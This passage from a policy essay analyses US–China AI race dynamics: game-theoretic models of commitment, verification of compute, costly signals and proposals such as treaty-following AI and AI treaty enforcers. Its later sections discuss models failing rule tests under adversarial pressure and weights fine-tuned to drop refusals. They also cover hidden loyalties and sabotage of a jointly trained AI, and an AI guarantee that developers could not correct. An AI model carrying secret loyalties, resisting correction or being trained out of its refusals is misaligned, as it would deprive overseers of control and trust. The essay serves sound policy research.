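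*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before anyone destroys anything. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising but risky technique, and the American president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten each other until both agree to ban it. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air, but no comparable signal exists for dangerous AI research. Kokotajlo replied that even a deal with little structure would be better than the present race, and that he would welcome a better procedure. He also expects the side falling behind to want a deal more than the leader does.

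That last claim is partly right. A trailing state should welcome limits on the leader more than the leader does, but only if it believes it is falling behind, and the critique's author doubts that China will believe this. China leads in electricity, batteries, robots and many other industries, and its leaders may not see an AI gap of some months as a threat.

Other countries would have a say too. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would bargain for their own advantage, as would any country asked to host data centers that a foreign power is supposed to be able to destroy. This is close to Chadefaux's problem of third parties. Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like it will happen.

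### Would fear of losing control be enough?

A leader that doesn't expect an attack might still accept limits if it feared its own AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) bases its case against racing on this fear. It adopts the assumptions of people who want to race, namely that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and care most about survival. It argues that on those assumptions a race invites attack and rushes the development of an AI that could overpower a superpower's military, including its own country's. Even if the AI's makers kept control of it, they could use it to take over their own government.

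They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two figures, which contradicts the text.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same, so even verification that is far from perfect can be enough.

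The argument depends on the 10 and the 2, which mean that a state would much rather have a shared pause than sole possession of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner and Amodei might share that preference if they thought their side would probably lose control of it, but a government confident in its engineers could prefer sole possession, and then it would race whatever its rival did.

In another of their examples, the American government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad for America as losing control, America builds. To reverse that choice, a deal would have to bring the chance of a Chinese breakthrough below 10 percent, the risk America sees in its own program. A government will therefore demand better verification if it thinks its own AI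 is safer.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a loss of control would have to be before states paused out of self-interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for everyone. A state that pauses while its rival races avoids adding to that risk but is less likely to win. They measure the harm of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

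The table applies their formulas to a race in which the loser gets nothing and the stronger contestant usually wins. It shows how bad a catastrophe would have to be for each side to pause if the other pauses too.

| Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Leader pauses if a catastrophe is at least | Trailing state pauses if a catastrophe is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times as bad as winning is good | 1.6 times |
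| 0.6 | 1.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.9 | any level | 3.7 times |

A wider lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the trailing state less willing. The trailing state has little chance of winning carefully, so it gains more by cutting corners. This counts against the view that a clear lead will get the trailing state to negotiate, though it supports that view's claim that a leader far ahead can be cautious. With the leader at 0.9, there is a range in which it pauses whatever its rival does, while the trailing state races to overtake it.

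Sharing the benefits would make the trailing state much more willing to pause. If the loser of a safe race got half of what the winner did, the trailing state in the bottom row would pause once a catastrophe was 1.3 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 3.7 times. Amodei's proposal to share benefits would have this effect if the trailing state believed the promise.

Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are limited today but improving, as experts, the public and governments take the risk of losing control of AI more seriously. In their model, however, a pause makes the race safe without changing the leader's chance of winning. If the loser gets nothing, a trailing state facing a leader with a 0.9 chance of winning can expect only a tenth of the prize. Fear of an accident can persuade such a state to slow down with everyone else, but it would still fear what the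 leader will do after winning safely.

### Sharing discoveries

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), considers a different trade, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind of technology. The paper compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other countries with civilian nuclear energy and those countries agree not to build bombs. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

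They argue that paying the laggard in money would fail. Yearly payments run into the commitment problem, and a laggard paid in full at the start could keep racing. Shared knowledge, by contrast, keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a reason to keep its word. In their model, sharing knowledge can work even when neither side can fully check on the other.

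When small advances in AI are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will agree to stay out of the race. When small advances are valuable and the reward for being first is huge, a deal is possible only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. If it is too large, the laggard's threat to race again is too weak to make the leader share anything. If Stafford and Trager are right, a commanding lead could prevent the deal it was expected to produce.

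The benefits Amodei's plan offers, such as cheaper medicine, would make people in China better off but wouldn't help China's AI developers catch up if America broke the deal. Sharing research results would help them catch up, so American officials would be reluctant to do it. Washington currently does the opposite by restricting China's access to chips.

### What inspectors would learn

All of these deals require each side to know roughly what the other is doing. As Katzke and Futerman relate, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this requirement is usually why arms control fails. Monitoring has to reveal enough for others to trust that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state, which may then prefer to pay for an arms race.

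A rival could use a list of AI data centers to choose targets. An inspector who checks that a cluster is not training a forbidden model might learn which weapons it helps to design, or copy the algorithms that make up much of the lead. The inspected state can't take back those secrets if the deal collapses. A trailing state that depends on hiding its weaknesses could lose more from inspections than from the limits. Iran refuses to readmit inspectors to its bombed sites because of the same fear.

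Katzke and Futerman draw on later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology isn't integrated into the rest of the economy and armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would meet both, because it would need the largest data centers and nobody would be using its product yet. States could also keep military AI in separate buildings. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their conclusion could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing power.

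The separation may already be hard to maintain, because companies train their best models to sell them, and a system that improves AI research is useful to any software firm. Plan A proposes making research public while keeping customers' data private. This would eliminate most of the secrets, and the leader would lose the most.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Governments would limit the computation used to train a model, track AI chips, check what they are used for and ban research that leads toward superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead and that verification could leak sensitive information.

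### Could anyone check by now?

Verification is most developed for things that are large and easy to see. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite photographs as one of several tools for monitoring a future agreement, because company publications are not reliable enough alone.

Tracking the chips would show more than photographs can. A chip can answer a signal from a trusted server, and the delay in its answer shows roughly how far the chip is from the server. This requires no site visit and reveals only a general location. But anyone who extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

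The hardest task is to show that a data center is running finished models for customers rather than training new ones. Inspectors might check every bit that leaves a rack of chips, or make the operator wipe the rack's memory so that a hidden training run could not continue. In an early test of memory wiping, the hardware firm Amodo Design needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack and apparently still left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

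*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that workable approaches exist for some agreements, and that research now could lower the costs and ease security worries. Harack sees much worse prospects for detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The field is still building prototypes, and the think tank IFP recommends that American agencies and companies build test equipment, hold prize competitions and construct a data center that outsiders could fully verify. Kokotajlo is more optimistic. He says that about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that governments could declare, that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that it would add at most 1 percent to the price of a new data center.

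Aschenbrenner expects both sides to cheat on any treaty signed in a close race, because he thinks a country could too easily sign and then carry on in secret.

Figures from the Plan A debate allow a rough estimate of how long a secret project would take. If each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, a project with 1 percent of the world's chips would be 25 times slower than one with all of them. An intelligence explosion that would take a year with every chip would take 25 years in secret, and the other side would probably notice. But Plan A lets the world's computing power grow a hundredfold by 2033. If 1 percent were still undeclared then, the secret project would have as much computing power as the whole world had when the deal began, and it could finish in about a year. Limits on chip production would therefore make breakout harder than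 limits on software alone would.

Counting chips also relies on the assumption that dangerous AI needs a lot of them. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to find a learning method efficient enough to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, but another replied that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. Nobody can settle this yet. If the first commenter is right, inspectors could count every large data center correctly and still miss a project building superhuman AI.

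A wide lead lets the leader accept imperfect inspections but makes them riskier for its rival. If America were two years ahead, a secret American project might need only weeks to win the race, so Beijing would need much better inspections than Washington would. It would need them inside the data centers that Washington would most want to keep closed.

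## Can the leader make its promise binding?

A leader that refuses to cap its AI can still try to convince its rival that it won't abuse the advantage. Patell and Guest describe how the United States might convince a rival of its restraint, which they define as a decision not to threaten another country's survival, even with AI that would make this easy.

A promise of restraint is weaker than a promise to divide the benefits fairly, because a restrained leader could still use its strength to win disputes over trade or technology. In the worked example, restraint would keep the trailing state from losing everything, but it would not guarantee that state 0.40 per period.

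Patell and Guest base their case on American self-interest. A preventive war with a near-equal power would badly hurt the United States even if it won, so Washington would benefit from making one less likely. They see a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the standoff stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

The promise would have to come from the government, although companies build the most advanced AI. Patell and Guest argue that the government could still buy the capabilities that matter, and that rivals may assume close ties between the two whether or not they exist. They cite research that found China's military analysts consistently linked Google DeepMind's abilities to American state power in their reactions to AlphaGo, the company's program that surpassed human players at the board game Go.

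### Small penalties and changing intentions

Governments usually make a promise believable by accepting a penalty for breaking it. This is harder when one side may gain a decisive strategic advantage, partly because a penalty that is large today may look trivial later. Losing $100 billion would hurt any government now, but it might hardly matter to one whose economy AI had made many times larger. Good behavior today is also weak evidence of how the United States would behave with such an advantage, because other countries can constrain it now and might not be able to then.

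Intentions can also change. New people take office: Gaddafi made his bargain with Bush and Blair, and their successors helped overthrow him. Leaders who stay in office may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. No American official has ever held as much power as superintelligence might bring, so China would have no record of how one would use it and might assume the worst.

### How large must the penalty be?

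The most familiar way to commit is to promise in public. An American president could declare that the United States will never use AI against another country's sovereignty, and anyone who broke that promise would lose the trust of voters and foreign governments. Political scientists call this tying hands, and the leader loses nothing unless it breaks its word.

Patell and Guest model such promises as a short game. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. A restrained leader gains nothing from dominating its rival, while an aggressive one gains a lot. The leader first chooses how large a penalty it would face for breaking its promise. The trailing state sees the penalty and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would hurt both sides and end the game. If it holds back, the leader achieves a decisive strategic advantage and then either exploits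 its rival or keeps its promise.

Suppose that war would cost each side 10, that exploitation would cost the trailing state 100, and that an aggressive leader would gain 50 from it. If the leader keeps its promise, both sides get 0. (These numbers are illustrative.)

With a penalty of 20, an aggressive leader would break its promise and gain 30. With a penalty of 60, it would lose 10 by breaking the promise, so it would keep the promise. In general, the promise holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. Both kinds of leader would then keep the promise, so the trailing state doesn't need to know which kind it faces. Even an aggressive leader would accept such a penalty if the alternative was an immediate war in which it would lose 10.

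The trailing state learns nothing about the leader's intentions from a smaller penalty. If a promise backed by a penalty of 20 were enough to prevent an attack, an aggressive leader would make it too, avoid the war and collect its 30 later. War would again do the trailing state a tenth as much harm as exploitation, so it would attack if it already thought the chance of facing an aggressive leader was above 10 percent.

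Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive leader might fear its rival catching up so much that it would rather fight now than make a promise and keep it. Suppose that keeping the promise would leave such a leader 15 worse off, breaking it would leave it 20 worse off once the penalty of 70 is counted, and war would leave it only 10 worse off. It would refuse to promise, and the refusal would reveal that it is aggressive. A restrained leader could then prove itself by promising, but the aggressive leader would still end up at war.

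In the worked example from earlier sections, the two sides might agree on a permanent split of 0.60 for the leader and 0.40 for the trailing state. After the shift in power, the leader could take 0.92 by dictating terms. At a δ of 0.95, the extra 0.32 per period has a present value of 6.4, or 6.4 times the total at stake in a single period. The penalty for breaking the agreement would have to be at least that large.

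A damaged reputation probably could not hurt a government that much. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the country seemed to benefit. Tingley's survey, in which most Americans declined to demand more land after their country grew stronger, is somewhat more encouraging. Foreign governments punish broken promises in their later dealings with the country that broke them, but a dominant state might no longer need those dealings. Patell and Guest think such a state would still lose something by breaking its word, because ruling the world by force is less attractive than growing rich while others admire you. They don't think this loss would be enough by itself to make the state keep its promise.

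Changing intentions make the problem worse. In the game, the trailing state also attacks if it sees more than a 10 percent chance that a restrained leader will later turn aggressive. A penalty large enough to deter any aggressive leader would also deter one that turned aggressive later. But the penalty may be too small to deter a successor who wants domination more than anyone expected, such as one who would gain 80 from it and faces a penalty of only 60. If each American presidential election had a 5 percent chance of producing such a successor, the chance after three elections would be about 14 percent, which is above the 10 percent threshold.

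### Paying to look trustworthy

A leader could also spend something now to prove its good intentions. Kai Quek, who ran the experiments on private information and commitment, sorts costly signals by when a state pays and whether the payment depends on what it does later. The table applies his four types of signal to the same game. The signal costs 60, and an aggressive leader would gain 50 from domination.

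| Signal | When the leader pays | What an aggressive leader gets if it keeps its promise | What it gets if it breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | later, only if it breaks its promise | 0 | −10 |
| Sunk cost | now, whatever it does later | −60 | −10 |
| Installment costs | later, whatever it does | −60 | −10 |
| Reducible cost | now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | 0 | −10 |

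An aggressive leader keeps its promise only in the first and last rows. A sunk or installment cost does not change its choice, because the leader bears that cost either way and domination is still worth 50 more than restraint.

Sunk costs do work for threats. Mobilizing an army is expensive, so a state that does it shows that it cares about the dispute. Keeping a nuclear base in an ally's territory, an installment cost, shows this year after year. But an aggressive leader gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a war until it dominates. In the game, a restrained leader would give up at most 10 to prevent the war, and an aggressive one at most 60. A sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore already have deterred the restrained one.

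Quek's example of a reducible cost is a government that builds bomb shelters. It pays for them now and recovers some of their value if war comes, because fewer of its people die. Patell and Guest reverse this with what amounts to a deposit, which the leader recovers by leaving its rival alone. The deposit has to be as large as the penalty for breaking a public promise, but it doesn't depend on voters' disapproval or on other countries' leverage.

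A deposit adds a risk for the leader. In the game, a leader that has put up 60 loses it if the trailing state attacks anyway, bringing its total loss to 70. A restrained leader might therefore hesitate to put up the deposit unless it was sure its rival would believe its promise.

### What Washington could do now

Several modest measures together might reassure China more than any one alone. Patell and Guest suggest regular talks, in which American officials could repeat their assurances as governments change and find out whether Beijing believes them. The president could also appoint military and intelligence chiefs with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty.

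Congress could make a surprise attack harder to launch. Presidents have used force for up to 60 days without congressional approval, and in 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the law that sets this limit. A new law could require the president to consult Congress before any first strike, which Patell and Guest define as an attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation.

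The wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Covert operations have even looser rules, and in some circumstances a president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders. But stricter rules for secret AI weapons might convince China that such weapons were coming.

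All of these measures make breaking the promise more politically damaging, but none comes near the penalty the game requires, and a later Congress could repeal the laws.

Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI programs. He also wants the United States to use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that it does not seem to be trying to subjugate other countries. He accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and relies mainly on resilience, as Frelinger and Mueller do.

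In a mutual pledge not to attack, the leader would give up an option it has little reason to use, while the trailing state would give up what may be its only way to stop the shift in power. Mazarr expects this imbalance to matter less because he thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country can impose its will. If he is right, the commitment problem is fairly mild and a pledge might hold, but it would contribute little to keeping the peace.

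In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published in January 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" in an older sense. They want fewer military commitments abroad and more investment in the economy at home, and they think a gap with a rival matters only if it threatens America's own security. A government that believed this would gain less from domination, so a smaller penalty would be enough to bind it. But a future president could drop the policy, and a Chinese official looking for a record of restraint would notice the overseas raids and threats to seize land that, as Lonergan and Jensen note, marked the first year of the second Trump administration.

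### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also consider stronger devices, which they call speculative. Of these, escrow is closest to the reducible cost in the game. A third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the United States keeps its promise.

If the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive leader could wait until then and attack. Using AI chips as the deposit would avoid this problem, because the United States could keep a large number of them in another country indefinitely and still use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its promise. Plan A's data centers in third countries rely on a similar threat, although they are mainly meant to limit power rather than to guarantee a promise.

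The size of the deposit is harder to get right. Suppose AI made domination worth 500 in the game instead of 50. A deposit of 60 would then be almost worthless as a guarantee. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI can't make more abundant, such as treasured historical artifacts. But a deposit large enough to matter would be very difficult to get through American politics.

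A dominant leader might also take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest suggest that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike in two places at once. But the host would then have to defy the most powerful country in the world on another country's behalf, and China might doubt its promise to do so almost as much as America's promise.

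In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields, which are weapons that can only defend. Such a weapon would stay locked until it detected signs of an enemy attack. The nearest precedent is the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, but those stop an individual officer from firing without permission and don't stop the government.

China would need proof that the United States could not remove the locks or build unlocked weapons elsewhere, and the locked weapons would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal. The shields would also have to recognize an attack correctly even if either side tried to deceive them. An American government that wanted to strike first could feed them false signs of an attack, and an enemy that planned to strike could try to hide the real ones. A geographic limit would be harder to fool, because the weapon would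 only need to track its own location. Patell and Guest give the example of a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace. Such a missile could not be used to retaliate either, so the United States would be very unlikely to accept this limit on the weapons it relies on for deterrence.

A purely defensive weapon can also frighten a country that depends on nuclear retaliation. If American shields could stop every Chinese missile, the United States could attack with its other weapons and have much less fear of retaliation. Russia built the Poseidon torpedo partly because of similar worries about American missile defense.

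Automatic degradation would punish the leader without anyone having to decide to. If sensors detected an American first strike, a mechanism would lock or destroy important US assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centers. The 2015 Iran deal had a similar rule, which restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A dominant United States would switch off the mechanism if it could. Making that impossible would make a false alarm disastrous and give an enemy a strong reason to fake one.

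Patell and Guest add that China may already have a crude version of this power. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had gained lasting access to critical infrastructure in the United States. China can trust a threat it controls more easily than an American machine, but the United States is working to remove the hackers, and better AI would help it do so.

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept devices like these for now, and they aren't sure that it should. Washington would have to see a much greater risk of preventive war than it does today before accepting them.

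### AI that refuses to help

If AI systems do most of the work of governments and armies, a promise could bind the systems themselves. The earlier essay *Law-Following AI 3* starts from the point that a state acts only through its agents. If the agents would refuse to break a treaty, the government could not break it.

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that follow their instructions unless doing so would violate a treaty the state has designated. Patell and Guest similarly suggest writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how they want their AI to behave. The United States has already endorsed this principle in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, its joint statement with China.

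A government could adopt this rule now to signal what it values, even if it were easy to get around. A real guarantee would need AI that refused every such request, including those from its own government. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, because it would remove the option instead of discouraging its use.

Current models are far from that. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the company's specification on 596 short prompts. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe warn against reading much into the absolute scores, but the prompts described simple, everyday situations, and few involved a user trying to make the model misbehave.

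In November, Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, published a harder test that included prompts pressing the model to break a rule. GPT-5.5 violated the firmest rules in OpenAI's specification in 32 percent of tests, compared with 42 percent for the older GPT-4o. On Anthropic's own document, one of Anthropic's Claude models had no violations in 88 tests and another had 3 in 87, but the same models failed more than a fifth of the time on OpenAI's rules. The results also depended on which AI model judged the answers. In one comparison, GPT-4o's violation rate ranged from 22.5 to 42.5 percent across three judges.

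Neither test covered a government trying to conquer a rival, and developers would train models much harder to follow a rule that important. But even an unusually good score would not be enough, because a government could keep asking. If a model refused 99 percent of the time and attempts were independent, a government that tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

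The government may not need to trick the model, because anyone who holds its weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. So China would need to know both how the model behaved during an inspection and that nobody had changed it since.

Checking from outside is difficult even for the public in the developer's own country. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that a published specification is unlikely to reveal a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve a particular person or group. Developers might also misreport their results, and readers may not know whether the difference between 95 and 98 percent adherence matters. He wants developers to publish test results for every rule and reports of serious violations. He also suggests hardware that could prove a company's AI receives the instructions the company publishes. American security agencies would resist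 giving China this much information about a military system. Even complete openness about known systems would not show that the United States had no hidden ones.

The guarantee would also have to hold for each new generation of AI. A system that refuses to attack China might still help to build a successor that doesn't refuse. Patell and Guest describe a possible answer, in which each system helps to build its successor only if the successor carries the same guarantee. This would be very hard to achieve, and it conflicts with the basic safety goal of being able to correct an AI's aims when developers discover a mistake, because the guarantee would work only if they couldn't.

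An AI that refuses to design weapons can still invent things that other people turn into weapons. Better sensors for studying the ocean, for example, might help a navy find submarines. A rule broad enough to prevent this would stop much useful research.

Another proposal is to build the limits into the chips, which could block any AI system with certain dangerous abilities, whatever their owner wanted. The researchers who proposed this estimated in 2025 that the technology might take several years to develop. It would also face the problem of inventions with both peaceful and military uses.

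### Could AI enforce the treaty?

The commitment problem exists because no court has authority over the two governments. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI could fill that role, because advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them reliably for millions of years. If the major powers agreed to set up an institution run by such AI and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could uphold their agreement for as long.

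*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests "treaty bots", AI systems run by a third party that would enforce an agreement in a way both sides could verify. *Freeing Thucydides*, a post on LessWrong, develops the idea and credits it to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Within a country, people can rely on contracts because the state will punish whoever breaks them. Governments have occasionally built an enforcer above themselves, as the American states did when they gave control of their armed forces to a federal government. Rival powers have never had an institution they trusted enough for this, but they might trust an AI that would follow fixed rules forever.

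In the worked example, such an enforcer would solve the problem by holding the leader to the 0.60 and 0.40 split that both sides prefer to conflict. The trailing state would then no longer have a reason to act early.

The enforcer would need enough power to stop the leader, so the leader would have to hand over its military superiority before using it. That would mean giving up much of what it would lose under a cap on its AI. In the LessWrong post, the leaders of great powers make this choice because they already rely on AI for their armies and economies, and those systems advise them that a deal is better than the alternative. The handover could also happen in stages, with small agreements growing into larger ones.

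The trailing state would also have to trust the jointly trained AI itself. The post acknowledges that someone could subtly sabotage it, but expects that very capable systems could check each other well enough, for example by inspecting each other's weights. A gap in AI ability makes this harder, because the leader's systems would be better at hiding a loyalty and the trailing state's systems worse at finding it. A state that accepted the deal because it was losing the race would be relying on its weaker AI to check the leader's work.

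The enforcer would also have to be ready before the trailing state lost its chance to act, and the fast progress that would make the enforcer possible would also shorten that time. A reader of the post objected that rising stakes could make uncertainty about the winner intolerable and lead to war, and asked why we should expect AI to improve cooperation faster than it increases the danger. The post acknowledges that rapid change makes commitment problems worse, but argues that higher stakes also put more pressure on governments to negotiate.

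Unbreakable commitments could also be used to make threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that they could enable extortion and brinkmanship and leave no way out in a crisis. For example, a leader might bind its AI to attack unless its rival surrendered, then truthfully say it could no longer stop the attack. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect binding commitments to help both cooperation and coercion. Patell and Guest worry about a milder form of coercion, in which rivals pressure the United States into commitments that go well beyond respect for sovereignty.

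A perfectly enforced treaty would be just as hard to correct as to break. Its terms would reflect who was strong when it was signed. According to the LessWrong post, if the AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, a few rulers could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the constitution of a world government could last an extremely long time if AI protected it and no rival state competed with it. An AI enforcer would take away the hope people now have that a bad settlement will eventually collapse.

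### Promising before the winner is clear

Patell and Guest conclude that a promise of restraint is hardest to make when it matters most. If China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and would want to use it against China, fully reassuring China would take major policy changes and technical breakthroughs, and even these might not be enough. If Chinese leaders are unsure, as they probably are, much smaller measures could help. In models of shifting power, doubt can also keep the peace, as long as it reduces the shift in power that the trailing state expects.

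The earlier example of a Chinese decision to attack shows how large the difference is. Chinese leaders put the overall chance of exploitation at 15 percent and would attack if it were above 10 percent. The United States could prevent an attack by taking measures that cut its chance of abusing a decisive advantage from 50 to 33 percent. If China were certain that the United States would gain that advantage, the chance of abuse would have to fall to 10 percent.

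A promise also needs to last only until China expects to catch up. If each presidential election had a 5 percent chance of bringing in an aggressive successor, the chance over two elections would be just under 10 percent. A promise that had to hold for 20 years would be much less convincing.

Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* gives another reason to agree early. It compares a deal between great powers to insurance, which nobody can buy after the house has burned down. As long as each side might lose everything, both should prefer a guaranteed share to taking that risk.

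Suppose that without a deal one state wins the whole prize, and that each state values a share of the prize at the square root of that share, so the first half is worth much more than the second. A leader with a 0.6 chance of winning would then accept any share above 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent. In the table, conflict is assumed to destroy nothing, so the only gain from a deal is avoiding the gamble.

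| Leader's chance of ending up with everything | Least the leader would accept | Least the trailing state would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 36 percent | 16 percent | 48 percent |
| 0.90 | 81 percent | 1 percent | 18 percent |
| 0.98 | 96 percent | less than 1 percent | 4 percent |

As the lead becomes clearer, the two sides have less to gain from sharing, because a leader that is almost sure to win has little reason to give up part of its winnings to protect itself against losing.

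An early deal would still need an enforcer, and Forethought expects AI to help monitor and enforce it. One reader replied that powerful parties have often broken their earlier deals. Forethought also worries that governments would commit before they understood what they were giving away. It suggests limiting how much of the future anyone can sign over and allowing deals to be canceled if they were clearly mistaken from the start. In a treaty between rivals, a cancellation clause would bring back part of the commitment problem, because a leader that had grown much stronger could claim that the original deal was a mistake.

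Aschenbrenner would make his offer only once it is clear that the United States will win. By then, the United States would have less reason to share, and China would need much stronger proof of American restraint. Washington could take modest measures now, such as a public commitment, a war powers law and a line about sovereignty in its AI specifications. These would help most while Chinese leaders still doubt that they will lose.
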